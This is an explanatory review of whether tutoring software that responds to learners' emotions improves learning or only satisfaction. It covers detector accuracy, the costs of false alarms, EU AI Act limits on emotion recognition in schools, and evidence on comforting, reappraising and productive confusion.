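# Does responding to learners' emotions improve learning or only satisfaction?

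## What emotionally responsive tutors do and why they might teach better

An emotionally responsive tutor is a teaching program that estimates what a learner is feeling and changes what it says or teaches in response. A pupil who gets the same line of algebra wrong three times and starts hammering the keys might receive a word of sympathy, an easier problem or a fresh explanation. Researchers have built such programs since the early 2000s, often by adding emotional responses to an existing tutor for physics, algebra or computer literacy. They use the term *affect* for a learner's momentary feelings, including states such as boredom and confusion that mix feeling with thinking. The builders hope that pupils will learn more, but pupils may only enjoy the session more, or little may change.

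### The tutor underneath

The usual starting point for an emotionally responsive tutor is an intelligent tutoring system, software that models what a student knows and adapts problems, hints and feedback to it. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) describes four parts that specialists long used to define such a system: a store of the concepts and rules that experts use, a running record of what the student has learned, a module that chooses the next teaching move, and an interface. Older drill programs mark the finished answer, while an intelligent tutoring system also helps the student partway through a problem.

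In *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010) studied 140 pupils in the Philippines, aged 12 to 15, who each used an algebra tutor called Aplusix for 45 minutes. The pupil solves an equation one line at a time. Aplusix shows two black bars if the new line is equivalent to the one above, and two red bars with an X if it is not. It does not show which part of the line is wrong, but the pupil can look at the solution at any point.

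That design takes no account of how the pupil feels. In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Picard gave the name "affective computing" to computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotions. One of her examples was an imaginary computer piano teacher. If the pupil was making many errors and looked frustrated, it might slow down and offer encouragement; if the pupil was interested and playing well, it might set something harder. Its aim was to maximise pleasure and interest and minimise distress, and Picard noted that frustration usually comes before quitting. Kort, Reilly and Picard, in *An Affective Model of Interplay Between Emotions and Learning*, set the slightly different aim of recognising the learner's emotional state and responding so that learning goes at the best pace. The two aims overlap, but a program could make a lesson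 pleasant without helping the pupil learn.

### What students feel while using one

Baker and colleagues also studied AutoTutor, which holds typed conversations with students, and a puzzle game called The Incredible Machine. At regular intervals, students or trained observers labelled what each student was feeling. In *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions*, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues later studied how long such states last in 122 pupils playing a science game. A state's half-life is the time by which a pupil is as likely to have left it as to still be in it. They estimated it twice, once with software trained on observers' labels and once with software trained on pupils' own reports.

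| State | Meaning | Share of time (Baker and colleagues) | Half-life in seconds, observer labels / self-reports (Zambrano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | Interest that comes from involvement in the task | 60% | 260 / 62 |
| Confusion | A noticeable lack of understanding | 13% | 40 / 51 |
| Boredom | Weariness or restlessness from lack of interest | 4–6% | 319 / 93 |
| Frustration | Dissatisfaction or annoyance | 4–6% | 74 / 66 |

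The measured share of each emotion depends heavily on who judges it. In the science game, boredom made up 32% of pupils' own reports but 5% of observers' notes. In both kinds of data, boredom lasts longest and confusion fades fastest, so a tutor that takes a minute to respond to confusion will often respond after it has passed.

These states also lead into one another. D'Mello and Graesser, in *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning*, propose that an engaged student becomes confused when she hits an obstacle. If she works it out, she returns to engagement. If she does not, she becomes frustrated and eventually bored. D'Mello and Jensen, in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, read confusion as a sign of a problem with knowledge, boredom as a sign of too little stimulation, and frustration as a sign of an obstacle the student cannot easily get past.

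It is less obvious which of them a tutor should try to remove. Baker and colleagues measured how far one state or behaviour raises the chance of another above its ordinary rate:

L = [P(next | previous) − P(next)] / [1 − P(next)]

In Aplusix, boredom was followed by "gaming the system", meaning guessing or repeatedly asking for hints to get through without learning, with L = 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no more often than usual and 1 means always. In the puzzle game, the same link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Among the 39 Aplusix pupils who showed any frustration, it never preceded gaming. Baker and colleagues conclude that boredom deserves more attention than frustration, which in many cases may need no remedy. However, their observers returned to each Aplusix pupil only about every three minutes, so they could have missed a short burst of angry guessing.

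### From a feeling to a test score

A tutor's response to emotion raises learning only if each of several steps succeeds. The tutor has to detect the student's feeling and respond in a way that suits it. The feeling then has to change, and the change has to alter what the student attends to or how hard she works. Finally, the change in attention or effort has to produce a learning gain, which is the improvement from a test before teaching to an equivalent test after it, taken without help.

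Suppose Ana, who is thirteen, is solving 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 in a program like Aplusix. She writes 3x − 2 = 2x + 5 and gets red bars. She changes a sign, then something on the other side, and gets red bars both times. She starts sighing and hitting the keys, and the tutor classes her as frustrated. It tells her that many people make mistakes with brackets and asks her to try 3(10 − 2) both ways: 3 × 8 is 24, but 3 × 10 − 2 is 28. Ana calms down enough to stop changing signs at random and look at the bracket. The 3 has to multiply the 2 as well, so the line should be 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, and x is 11. On Friday's test she expands 4(y − 5) correctly.

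Suppose instead that the tutor classes her as frustrated and replies that this is a hard problem and she is doing really well. Ana likes that, and her annoyance fades. She opens the solution, copies the line, moves on, and gives the tutor five stars at the end. On Friday she writes 4y − 5. The tutor identified her emotion correctly and its reply made her feel better, but that didn't change how she worked. The response led directly to her liking the tutor, and a five-star rating is consistent with both this scenario and the previous one.

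*I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutors that respond to affect, describes an add-on to Aplusix. The add-on inferred pupils' feelings from the number of steps they took and the time they spent, and replied with motivational messages. In an experiment with 80 learners, they preferred the version with the add-on, but it did not improve their learning.

A pupil who enjoys the tutor may still learn more in the long run, because she may come back the next day, and the extra practice could raise her marks a month later. A single-session trial cannot test this, because the benefit would come from how much she practises over time.

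Ana did well that afternoon, but the tutor had both soothed her and given her a useful hint. The hint might have worked just as well on a calm pupil if delivered in a flat tone, so her score alone cannot show whether attention to her feelings helped.

### Why the feeling has to change the thinking

D'Mello and colleagues think it unlikely that affect causes learning directly. In their account, affect changes cognition, which then changes learning. Their example is anxiety, which reduces learning because thoughts of failing take up working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once. A tutor can therefore help by changing the task or the feeling, but either change improves learning only through its effect on how the student uses her attention and memory.

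In this account, pleasant feelings also have no fixed relation to good results. Positive affect can broaden attention, which helps creative problem solving, but it can also pull a student off the task. Negative affect can sharpen focus or, when extreme, narrow it into tunnel vision. Making pupils happier could therefore raise scores, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on how the mood affects their work. D'Mello and colleagues present this as a working assumption and do not test it in the review, but it fits the Aplusix add-on and the finding that frustrated pupils did not go on to game the system.

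### The plateau

The hope for a sizeable gain comes from a puzzle about tutoring in general. Specialists long believed that intelligent tutoring systems taught better than drill programs, and that human tutors taught better still. In the conventional figures that Kulik and Fletcher report, drill programs raised test scores by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), intelligent tutoring systems by about 1, and human tutors by 2.

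VanLehn (2008) argued in a talk that tutoring stops getting more effective beyond a certain level of interaction, which he called an interaction plateau. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* explains the idea with physics homework. A student might get help from a human tutor over an audio line, from a program that checks each step, or from a website that marks only the final answer. If there is a plateau, the human and the step-checking program should be equally effective, and both should be more effective than the website. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a slide drawn from VanLehn's 2011 review, gives effect sizes that fit this pattern, with 0.79 for human tutoring, 0.76 for tutors that work step by step, and 0.31 for those that respond only to answers.

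D'Mello and colleagues ask whether tutoring systems have stopped improving partly because their designers modelled cognition and largely ignored emotion and motivation. If so, systems that attend to emotion might teach better.

Human tutors are on the plateau too, which counts against this argument. They can see a pupil's face and hear her sigh, yet on VanLehn's figures they teach almost no better than a program that cannot. D'Mello and colleagues note in their review that people are not very good at perceiving and responding to others' feelings, and overestimate their ability to do it. Human tutors may therefore be failing to use this information. But then a machine would have to succeed at something that people mostly do badly, with poorer sensing and fewer ways to respond.

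The plateau is also less certain than the two near-equal numbers suggest. Kulik and Fletcher found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations across 50 evaluations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. Other reviews they discuss report gains from about 0.05, in school mathematics, to 0.58. In one review of college studies, students with human tutors outperformed those using intelligent tutoring systems by 0.25, which would mean the systems still had room to improve. All these figures are for whole tutoring systems, so finding out whether responding to emotions adds anything requires comparing a tutor that does it with the same tutor without it.

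### Four possible answers, and the terms for telling them apart

Satisfaction here means what learners say about the tutor or the session, such as how much they enjoyed it, liked it or thought they learned. Emotional responses could raise learning only, satisfaction only, both, or neither. The Aplusix add-on seems to have raised satisfaction only. D'Mello and colleagues describe a tutor that comes close to raising learning only. GazeTutor, which teaches biology, tracked the eyes of 48 learners, told them to pay attention when their gaze wandered, and repeated what they had missed. Scores on deep-reasoning questions went up, but reported motivation and engagement did not. GazeTutor is similar to an emotionally responsive tutor but not quite one, because it responded to lapses of attention, which often come before boredom.

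Suppose a school with 200 pupils wants to know which answer is true of Ana's tutor. In a randomised trial, chance decides which 100 pupils get the emotional responses and which 100 get the same tutor without them, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck. In a quasi-experiment, the groups form some other way, perhaps because one teacher volunteered her class, so differences between the classes are hard to separate from the tutor's effect.

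Suppose pupils whose tutor responds to their emotions average 66 on the final test and the others average 62, with a standard deviation of 16. The effect size (d) is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 4 / 16, or 0.25. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the responses made no difference. It is about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimated difference, here about −0.4 to 8.4 points, calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95 of every 100 such trials.

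The school can't rule out a benefit from the responses, because the interval includes a gain of half a standard deviation. The same caution applies to the Aplusix add-on. If its 80 learners were split evenly into two groups, the interval would extend about 0.44 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the study could miss a worthwhile gain.

A subgroup effect is one that differs between kinds of learner. Responding to emotions might help pupils who began with low scores and do nothing for the rest, or even hold them back. Researchers who check enough subgroups will find a difference by chance, so a difference they predicted in advance deserves more trust. D'Mello and colleagues found that the effectiveness of these tutors almost always varied with the learner's gender, prior knowledge or aptitude, or with features of the session, such as how hard the material was.

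## Detecting a learner's emotion and counting the cost of errors

A tutor that responds to emotion needs a detector, a program that labels what a student says or does, for example as "frustrated" or "not frustrated". When the detector is wrong, the tutor either fails to respond to a frustrated student or interrupts a calm one unnecessarily. ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that holds spoken conversations with college students, is a good example of how researchers build a detector and how often it is wrong.

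### Building a detector

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of an Automatic User Disengagement Detector*, Forbes-Riley, Litman and colleagues (2012) tried to detect disengagement, which they define as answering with little effort or without caring whether the answer is appropriate. They used recordings from a 2008 experiment in which 72 students with no college physics each worked through six problems with ITSPOKE. The students spoke 7,216 answers into a headset microphone.

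A trained annotator then labelled every answer, marking 16% as disengaged and 21% as uncertain. The answers included "I have no idea", said with a sigh, and "gravity", sung, which was labelled disengaged even though it was correct.

Next, the researchers chose the signals. Software measured the length, pitch and loudness of each answer and how long the student paused before it. It also recorded the words, the question, whether the answer was correct, and how many turns had passed since the last correct answer. The researchers added the student's gender and pretest score.

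A learning program then searched for rules linking these signals to the annotator's labels and produced a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. The most important signal was the pause, and the tree classified an answer that came within a quarter of a second as disengaged. The next most important signals were certain words, including "friction" and "greater". Students who did not know how many forces to list sometimes added "friction", and "greater" came up in questions with so few options that students could guess. These clues depend on ITSPOKE's physics questions, so a detector for algebra would probably need new recordings and labels.

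The researchers split the answers into ten parts, trained the detector on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. They do not report whether they kept each student's answers in the same part. If the same student's answers were in both the training and test sets, the scores may overstate how well the detector works on students it was not trained on.

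### People disagree about the labels

A detector learns to copy its labels, including any mistakes in them. To see how consistent the labels were, a second trained annotator labelled some of the same answers. Forbes-Riley and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.55 for disengagement and, on earlier recordings, 0.62 for uncertainty. If two judges each call 16% of answers disengaged, they would agree on 73% of answers by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 means they agree on about 88%. Most of that agreement is on answers that neither judge calls disengaged. When one judge calls an answer disengaged, the other agrees only about 62% of the time.

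Researchers can also ask the student or a peer to rate the student's feelings. In an experiment with AutoTutor, the student, a peer and two trained judges each did this after the session, and the trained judges were the most consistent. Forbes-Riley and colleagues cite a second comparison with the same result. They add that trained judges and self-reports can both be wrong when students hide their feelings.

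Two trained observers can agree and both be wrong, because training teaches them to apply the same rules. The student has information that no observer has, though she may not want to admit that she is bored. In Zambrano and colleagues' science game, students reported far more boredom than observers noted, so a detector that copied the observers perfectly would have scored poorly against the students' own reports.

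### What an F-score of 69% means

ITSPOKE's disengagement detector labelled 83.1% of answers correctly. A program that called every answer engaged would have scored 83.8%, because 83.8% of them were. Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is rare, so researchers also report precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector catches. The F-score combines them:

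F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Forbes-Riley and colleagues averaged precision, recall and F-score across disengaged and engaged answers, weighting the two groups equally. The detector's average F-score was 68.8%. A program that labels every answer "engaged" averages 45.6%, because its F-score is 91% on engaged answers and zero on disengaged ones.

Average recall doesn't show how often the detector is right when it flags a student. Together with the published accuracy, it implies that the detector caught about 47% of disengaged answers and that about 48% of its flags were correct. However, a second trained human would have agreed with the first on only about 62% of such cases.

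*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) reports a corresponding F-score of 68% for ITSPOKE's uncertainty detector and describes both scores as level with the best detectors elsewhere. Both scores come from earlier versions of the detectors. Litman and Forbes-Riley's 2014 trial, in which responding to students' states raised learning only among men, used newer versions whose output they had not yet compared with human labels.

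AutoTutor's detectors, which used features of the conversation, had similar limits. They identified the right state out of five 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In distinguishing one emotion from a neutral state, they were right 68% of the time for confusion and 78% for frustration, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed with human judges about as well as the learners and peers did, but less well than the trained judges did.

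Forbes-Riley and colleagues argue that imperfect labels are still useful. The number of disengaged answers each student gave correlated with learning gain at −0.35 using the annotator's labels and −0.31 using the detector's, so students with more disengaged answers tended to learn less by either count. The average counts were also close, at 12.3 per student for the annotator and 12.6 for the detector. But a count can be roughly right when many individual labels are wrong, because missed cases and false alarms cancel out. A tutor responds to one answer at a time, so it needs the individual labels to be right.

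### Other signals and how researchers check them

Many detectors use sensors. *Enhancing Online Learning by Integrating Biosensors and Multimodal Learning Analytics* (2025), a review, covers brain-wave headsets, microphones and mouse tracking. Sensors can pick up a frown or a sigh that keyboard data would miss, but schools have to buy them and pupils have to tolerate them. *E3Sense* (2026) tracks engagement with sensors worn on the head. Two other recent projects provide shared tests so that researchers can compare detectors on the same recordings. *EduGage* (2026) covers sensing engagement while people learn from videos, and *ConfusionBench* (2026) covers recognising confusion in educational videos and locating when it occurs.

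Interaction logs cost much less, since the tutor already records every click. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (2026) applies simple rules to such logs, labelling a pupil "idle" after two minutes without any action and "struggling" after three or more failed attempts to master a skill. These rules detect behaviour, and inferring emotion from it is still a guess, since an idle pupil may be bored or may be working on paper.

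*DASKT* (2025) estimates pupils' feelings from their records in ASSISTments, an online maths tutor. Its estimates matched those of an older detector 73% of the time for confusion and 80% for boredom. Researchers had built the older detector from logs and classroom observations, so a match means that two programs produced the same estimate, and both may be wrong about the pupil. DASKT's 80% therefore can't be ranked above ITSPOKE's 69%, which came from a comparison with a person and used a different measure.

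Asking students how they feel avoids guessing, but it interrupts them and may change their feelings. A compromise is to let students correct the software's guesses. In tests of *MathBuddy* (2025), a maths tutor, participants reviewed the software's emotion labels for 460 of their own messages. However, people who see the software's label first may simply accept it.

Language models can now label the emotions in typed conversations without sensors or training examples. In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label 16,986 turns of conversation between 261 undergraduates and PyTutor, a programming tutor that gives hints and withholds complete solutions. Each model listed up to five emotions per turn, and the researchers kept the one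 that the most models named. They classed 46% of student turns as neutral, 22% as confused, 16% as curious and 9% as frustrated. The 16,986 turns seem to include the tutor's own, because the 3,910 neutral student turns were 45.8% of the student total, which implies only about 8,540 student turns.

Zhang and colleagues had no human labels to check against, which they name as their most important limitation. Agreement among three models is a weak substitute, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. For example, all three may label an angry student's "ok" as neutral. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better, but testing this would require comparing their labels with people's.

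*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) compares a language model's labels with those of human coders. It counts a student as confused only if the student repeats a question, rephrases the same confusion or makes the same error again. The first message in a conversation always counts as not confused, even if it reads "I'm completely lost".

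### What false alarms do to a good response

In an example with invented numbers, Ana's class produces 1,000 turns in an afternoon, and the pupil is frustrated in 150 of them. The detector catches 70% of the frustrated turns and wrongly flags 15% of the rest.

| | Frustrated | Not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 105 | 128 | 233 |
| No alarm | 45 | 722 | 767 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

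Only 105 of the 233 alarms, about 45%, are correct. Calm turns are so common that the small share the detector wrongly flags outnumbers the frustrated turns it catches.

Suppose that responding to a frustrated pupil raises her chance of solving the next problem by 10 percentage points, and that responding to a calm pupil lowers hers by 3 points because it breaks her concentration. The correct alarms add 10.5 solved problems and the false alarms lose 3.8, for a net gain of 6.7. A perfect detector would have added 15, so errors remove more than half of the benefit. Missed frustrated pupils account for slightly more of this loss than false alarms do.

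Detection errors also affect how to interpret a trial. If the response would raise test scores by 0.25 standard deviations with perfect detection, and errors shrink the gain in the same proportion, pupils would gain only about 0.11. Researchers would then need about 2,500 pupils for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 500 for the full effect. When a smaller trial finds nothing, the response may be useless, or the detector may have kept triggering it at the wrong moments. A Wizard-of-Oz study can help separate these explanations, because a hidden person does part of the machine's work, such as recognising emotion.

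The problem gets worse when the emotion is rarer. With 50 frustrated turns in 1,000, about the rate that Baker and colleagues observed, the same detector would give 35 correct alarms and about 143 false ones. The correct alarms would add 3.5 solved problems and the false ones would lose 4.3, so the class would solve slightly fewer problems than with a tutor that ignored feelings.

A designer can reduce the damage by having the tutor respond only when the detector is sure enough. If a well-timed response brings a benefit b, a mistimed one does harm h, and the probability that the pupil is frustrated is p, then responding is worthwhile when

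p > h / (b + h)

With a benefit of 10 points and a harm of 3, the tutor should respond whenever the probability is above 23%. If the harm were 8 points, the threshold would rise to 44%. When a student gave a correct but disengaged answer in Litman and Forbes-Riley's trial, ITSPOKE showed a progress chart and gave a short tip, so a false alarm probably wasted little more than a few seconds. Moving a pupil to easier problems by mistake could do far more harm. Using the formula also requires trustworthy probabilities and measured values for b and h, and a detector's F-score provides none of these.

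### What European law allows in schools

In the European Union, the law also affects which signals a system can use. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans selling, deploying or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's stated reasons for the ban include the systems' limited reliability and students' vulnerable position.

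The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret "emotion" broadly. They apply the ban to public and private institutions, to students of any age, and to online as well as classroom teaching. Their examples show where the Commission draws the line:

| Use of AI | Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| A school infers students' interest and attention with emotion recognition | Banned |
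| A learner uses a language app with emotion recognition outside any institution | Allowed |
| A school requires its students to use that app | Banned |
| An institution tracks eye movements in an online exam to detect cheating | Allowed |
| The exam software also detects anxiety | Banned |
| Trainee actors or teachers use emotion recognition in role-play, with no effect on their marks | Allowed |

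The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Emotion recognition may assist students with autism for medical reasons, and therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. The safety exception covers protecting life and health. A school can't use either exception to monitor general wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with learning.

The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or way of moving, such as facial expressions, voice, posture, heartbeat and typing rhythm. The ban does not cover written text. On this reading, a European school could not use ITSPOKE's detector, which relies on pitch and pauses, but it could use a tutor that looks for frustration only in the words a pupil types. The ban would apply if the tutor also inferred emotion from how she typed them. It probably does not cover records of wrong answers and hint requests,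 though the guidelines' examples do not settle this.

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes that limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. Most emotionally responsive tutors fit that description, since their main function is teaching. The Commission's exam example suggests that the ban covers them.

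The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur that lists monitoring students' attention among its examples. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the opening article of the think tank's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The ban still applies in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left point (f) unchanged. Emotion recognition from biometric data outside schools and workplaces, such as in a language app used at home, is legal but counts as high-risk. The duties for such systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

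## Choosing between comfort, different teaching and leaving the learner to struggle

Once a detector has labelled Ana as frustrated, her tutor can comfort her, teach the bracket in a different way, or leave her to work it out. The psychologist James Gross's model of how people regulate their emotions helps to sort these options. D'Mello and colleagues, who apply the model to tutoring, explain that a feeling arises when a person meets a situation, pays attention to it and interprets it. A tutor can step in at any of those points, or act on the reaction once the feeling has arisen.

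| Where the response acts | What changes | What Ana's tutor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the situation | Which task she meets | Let her choose between equations and a word problem before she starts |
| Modifying the situation | The task she already has | Split it up: "Let's do 3(10 − 2) first." |
| Directing attention | What she notices | "Look at the number just outside the bracket." |
| Changing the interpretation | What the situation means to her | "Red bars show you which line to fix. They don't mean you're bad at algebra." |
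| Changing the reaction | The feeling itself, or how she shows it | Speak in a sympathetic voice and suggest a slow breath |

One reply can respond to a learner's emotions in several ways at once. Affective AutoTutor, an emotionally responsive version of AutoTutor, used a sympathetic face and voice to tell confused students that "some of this material can be confusing", which blamed the material for their confusion.

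Changing the task or directing a pupil's attention alters what she works on, so it can raise her score even if her mood stays the same, as GazeTutor seems to have done. Sympathy and reinterpretation don't change the algebra in front of her, so they can raise her score only by changing how she feels.

### When a bad feeling is useful

Confusion is unpleasant, but it can push a student to fix a gap in her knowledge. If the tutor immediately replaces Ana's equation with x − 2 = 5, she will stop being confused but will also lose her reason to find out what the bracket does.

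*Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) describes two views of how long a tutor should wait before helping a confused student. In the first, which goes back to Jean Piaget, the student has to stay in cognitive conflict long enough to reflect and correct herself. In the second, which goes back to Lev Vygotsky, a long struggle is unproductive, and the tutor should step in with direct questions and explanations.

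*Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), by D'Mello, Lehman, Pekrun and Graesser, tested whether confusion helps learning by deliberately causing it. In two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, each learner discussed flawed scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. For example, they discussed whether the control group was appropriate in a study describing a diet pill that caused significant weight loss in a month. In some conversations both characters gave the correct opinion, and in others they contradicted each other. The learner then had to give an opinion.

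Contradictions made learners more confused. Learners who were confused by them scored substantially higher on multiple-choice questions and on tests of transfer, which is the use of what was learned on problems that differ from those practised. The contradictions had no effect on learning among those who did not become confused.

The experimenters controlled when the characters disagreed but not who became confused, so the experiment doesn't show that confusion caused the learning. The confused learners may have learned more because they were the ones listening.

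Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 learners hear the characters disagree and 100 hear them agree. In each group, 60 learners are paying attention and would score 50% whatever they heard, and the other 40 would score 30%. Only the attentive learners notice the disagreement and become confused. These confused learners average 50%, against 42% for the whole agreement group, so confusion seems to add 8 percentage points when it adds nothing. Comparing the two full groups avoids this mistake, because both average 42%.

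Comparing only the confused learners in each group would not solve the problem. Lehman suggests that a student who is confused even when both characters agree on the right answer may be closer to hopelessly lost. That student would be a poor match for one who has spotted a real contradiction.

Lehman ran two further experiments that allow the fairer comparison, and contradictions did not raise test scores overall in either. In the experiment with 180 students, participants found the flaw in new, similar studies 34–35% of the time after a contradiction and 36% of the time after agreement. After a contradiction, they did significantly worse on questions about designing a study, answering 24–28% correctly compared with 35% after agreement.

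These results are weaker evidence against confusion than they seem, because the contradictions caused little extra confusion. Students reported being confused in 59% of the conversations with a contradiction and 53% of those without one. If each extra case of confusion raised the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, the average would rise by only 1.2 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Lehman also gave every student an explanatory text afterwards, which may have evened out the groups. It is still unclear whether confusion itself helps, but it is fairly clear that confusing people on purpose is not a reliable way to teach them.

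D'Mello and colleagues use the term "productive confusion" when four conditions hold:

- The confusion is about the material, and not about, say, which button to press.
- The learner works on resolving it.
- She is able to resolve it.
- The tutor gives support when she needs it.

Ana meets the first condition when she wonders why 3x − 2 is wrong. If she changes signs at random, she fails the second, and if nobody has taught her to expand a bracket, she fails the third. Lehman describes an experiment in which people read about everyday devices, such as a cylinder lock, and then had to figure out why one had stopped working. Those who partly resolved their confusion understood the device better than those who did not. This result fits the conditions, although people who resolve their confusion may already have been better at the subject.

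The conditions suggest a compromise between waiting and helping. Lehman cites a recommendation, based on more than 100 hours of human tutoring, that the tutor ask the student to reason her way to an answer, ask her to explain it, and supply the solution only if the student fails.

### Encouragement or instruction for a confused learner

Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of feedback on students' affective states*, looked at which messages get pupils out of confusion while developing iTalk2Learn, a fractions tutor that listens to pupils speak. In a Wizard-of-Oz pilot, hidden people sent 396 scripted messages to 26 pupils aged 9 and 10. Researchers used screen and voice recordings to judge what each pupil felt before and after each message. The table shows how often a confused pupil moved into "flow", meaning engagement with the task.

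| Message to a confused pupil | Moved into flow |
|---|---|
| Encouragement, such as praise for working hard | 68% |
| Instructions for the next step | 67% |
| Prompt to go to the next task | 63% |
| Question asking the pupil to reflect | 48% |
| Prompt to think aloud | 38% |
| Hint or question about the problem | 34% |
| Prompt to use mathematical vocabulary | 25% |

In the pilot by Grawemeyer and colleagues, encouragement kept pupils calm and engaged about as well as instruction did, and messages that asked for more thought did worst. The pilot did not measure learning, and a designer who cares most about learning might rank the messages differently, because a hint that keeps a pupil confused for another minute may also be the one that makes her understand fractions.

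The percentages also reflect when the hidden people sent each message. The example of a prompt to move on begins "Well done", so some pupils who received such prompts had probably just finished a task. The judgements of pupils' feelings were also not very reliable, with a kappa of 0.46 in the first set of sessions and 0.56 in the second. When pupils were frustrated, 60% of the encouraging messages moved them into flow, but there were only 36 cases of frustration across all the message types.

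Lehman's experiment with 180 students did include tests. After each discussion, the tutor character gave one of four messages, whether or not the student was confused. One group got only encouragement. The other three groups got the same encouragement after the tutor blamed the difficult material, blamed its own poor explanation, or said that confusion is good for learning. Lehman expected the last message to work best because it presents confusion as an opportunity. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tests.

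Every group received some encouragement, so the experiment can't show that encouragement is useless. It suggests that the exact wording matters little, at least when the encouragement is only a couple of sentences long. Lehman notes that successful efforts to change how students explain their failures have used whole training sessions, with a video and a discussion.

In the companion experiment, Lehman varied the task. Students who read an explanation while writing an argument to convince an imaginary newcomer generally did best on the tests, but those who only read did about as well on the problems least like the ones they had practised. How students used the explanation seems to have mattered more than the tutor's attempts to cheer them up, though Lehman did not compare the two approaches directly.

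Students' preferences follow the same pattern. Lehman asked 105 undergraduates to rate possible responses from 1 (not at all helpful) to 6 (very helpful). For confusion, they preferred more information (5.15) to encouragement (4.64) or a break (3.64). For boredom, they preferred a break (4.79) and rated more information near the bottom (3.50). Lehman also studied ten expert human tutors over 50 sessions, and they most often answered confusion with direct instruction. Neither result shows which response teaches best, since students may want whatever relieves the feeling fastest and tutors may be giving it to them.

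### Giving a dull task a new meaning

The best evidence for changing a learner's feelings comes from experiments on reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently in order to feel differently about it. *Affect Regulation During Learning* (Strain and D'Mello, 2014) reports two such experiments with adults.

In the first, 93 people spent 45 minutes online studying the US Constitution and Bill of Rights. One group had to imagine applying for a copy-editing job at a powerful law firm and check the text for errors to prove their skill. A second group checked for errors without the story, and a third just studied.

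People given the story reported more engagement and less confusion and frustration than those who only studied, and they scored higher on the knowledge tests. They also felt better and scored higher than people who only checked for errors, so the checking does not explain the gain. The second experiment, with 138 people, compared the same story with reappraisals people devised themselves, hiding all signs of emotion, and using no strategy. Reappraisal again raised engagement and scores.

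In the second experiment, a statistical analysis suggested that engagement accounted for part of the gain in learning. An emotionally responsive tutor depends on this link between feelings and test scores. However, Strain and D'Mello assigned people to strategies, not to levels of engagement, so people who became more engaged may have differed in other ways. The same problem arises with confusion.

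In *Emotion Regulation to Facilitate the Process and Products of Learning*, Strain (2014) then tried to separate the effects of reappraisal and realistic context in 209 adults. Reappraisal raised both engagement and scores. Placing the task in a realistic context raised engagement but did not significantly raise scores, so a tutoring system designer who measured only engagement would have counted both as successes.

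Everyone in the reappraisal groups got the instructions, bored or not, so no detector was needed, and a tutor could do the same for a whole class. The experiments show that a new way of seeing a task can help people learn, but not that it helps more when it is suggested only after software detects signs of boredom.

### Why the cause of boredom matters

Reappraisal suits a bored learner who can do the work but sees no point in it. Learners who are bored for other reasons need something else. In Pekrun's control-value theory, as D'Mello and colleagues summarise it, emotions in learning depend on how much control a student feels she has over the activity and its outcome, and on how much she values them. Boredom grows when she sees little value in the work, when it is so hard that she feels very little control, or when it is so easy that she feels very high control.

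Three pupils in Ana's class might therefore look equally bored. One has given up on expanding brackets and needs someone to teach her how. Another mastered it last year and needs harder problems. The third can do it but doesn't see the use of it, and might respond to an example about comparing phone contracts.

Giving the phone-contract example to the pupil who has given up could make things worse. D'Mello and colleagues cite a study by Durik and Harackiewicz in which researchers told students how maths was relevant to their lives. This lowered the value that students with low competence in maths placed on the subject, apparently because they found it threatening to hear that something they were bad at mattered.

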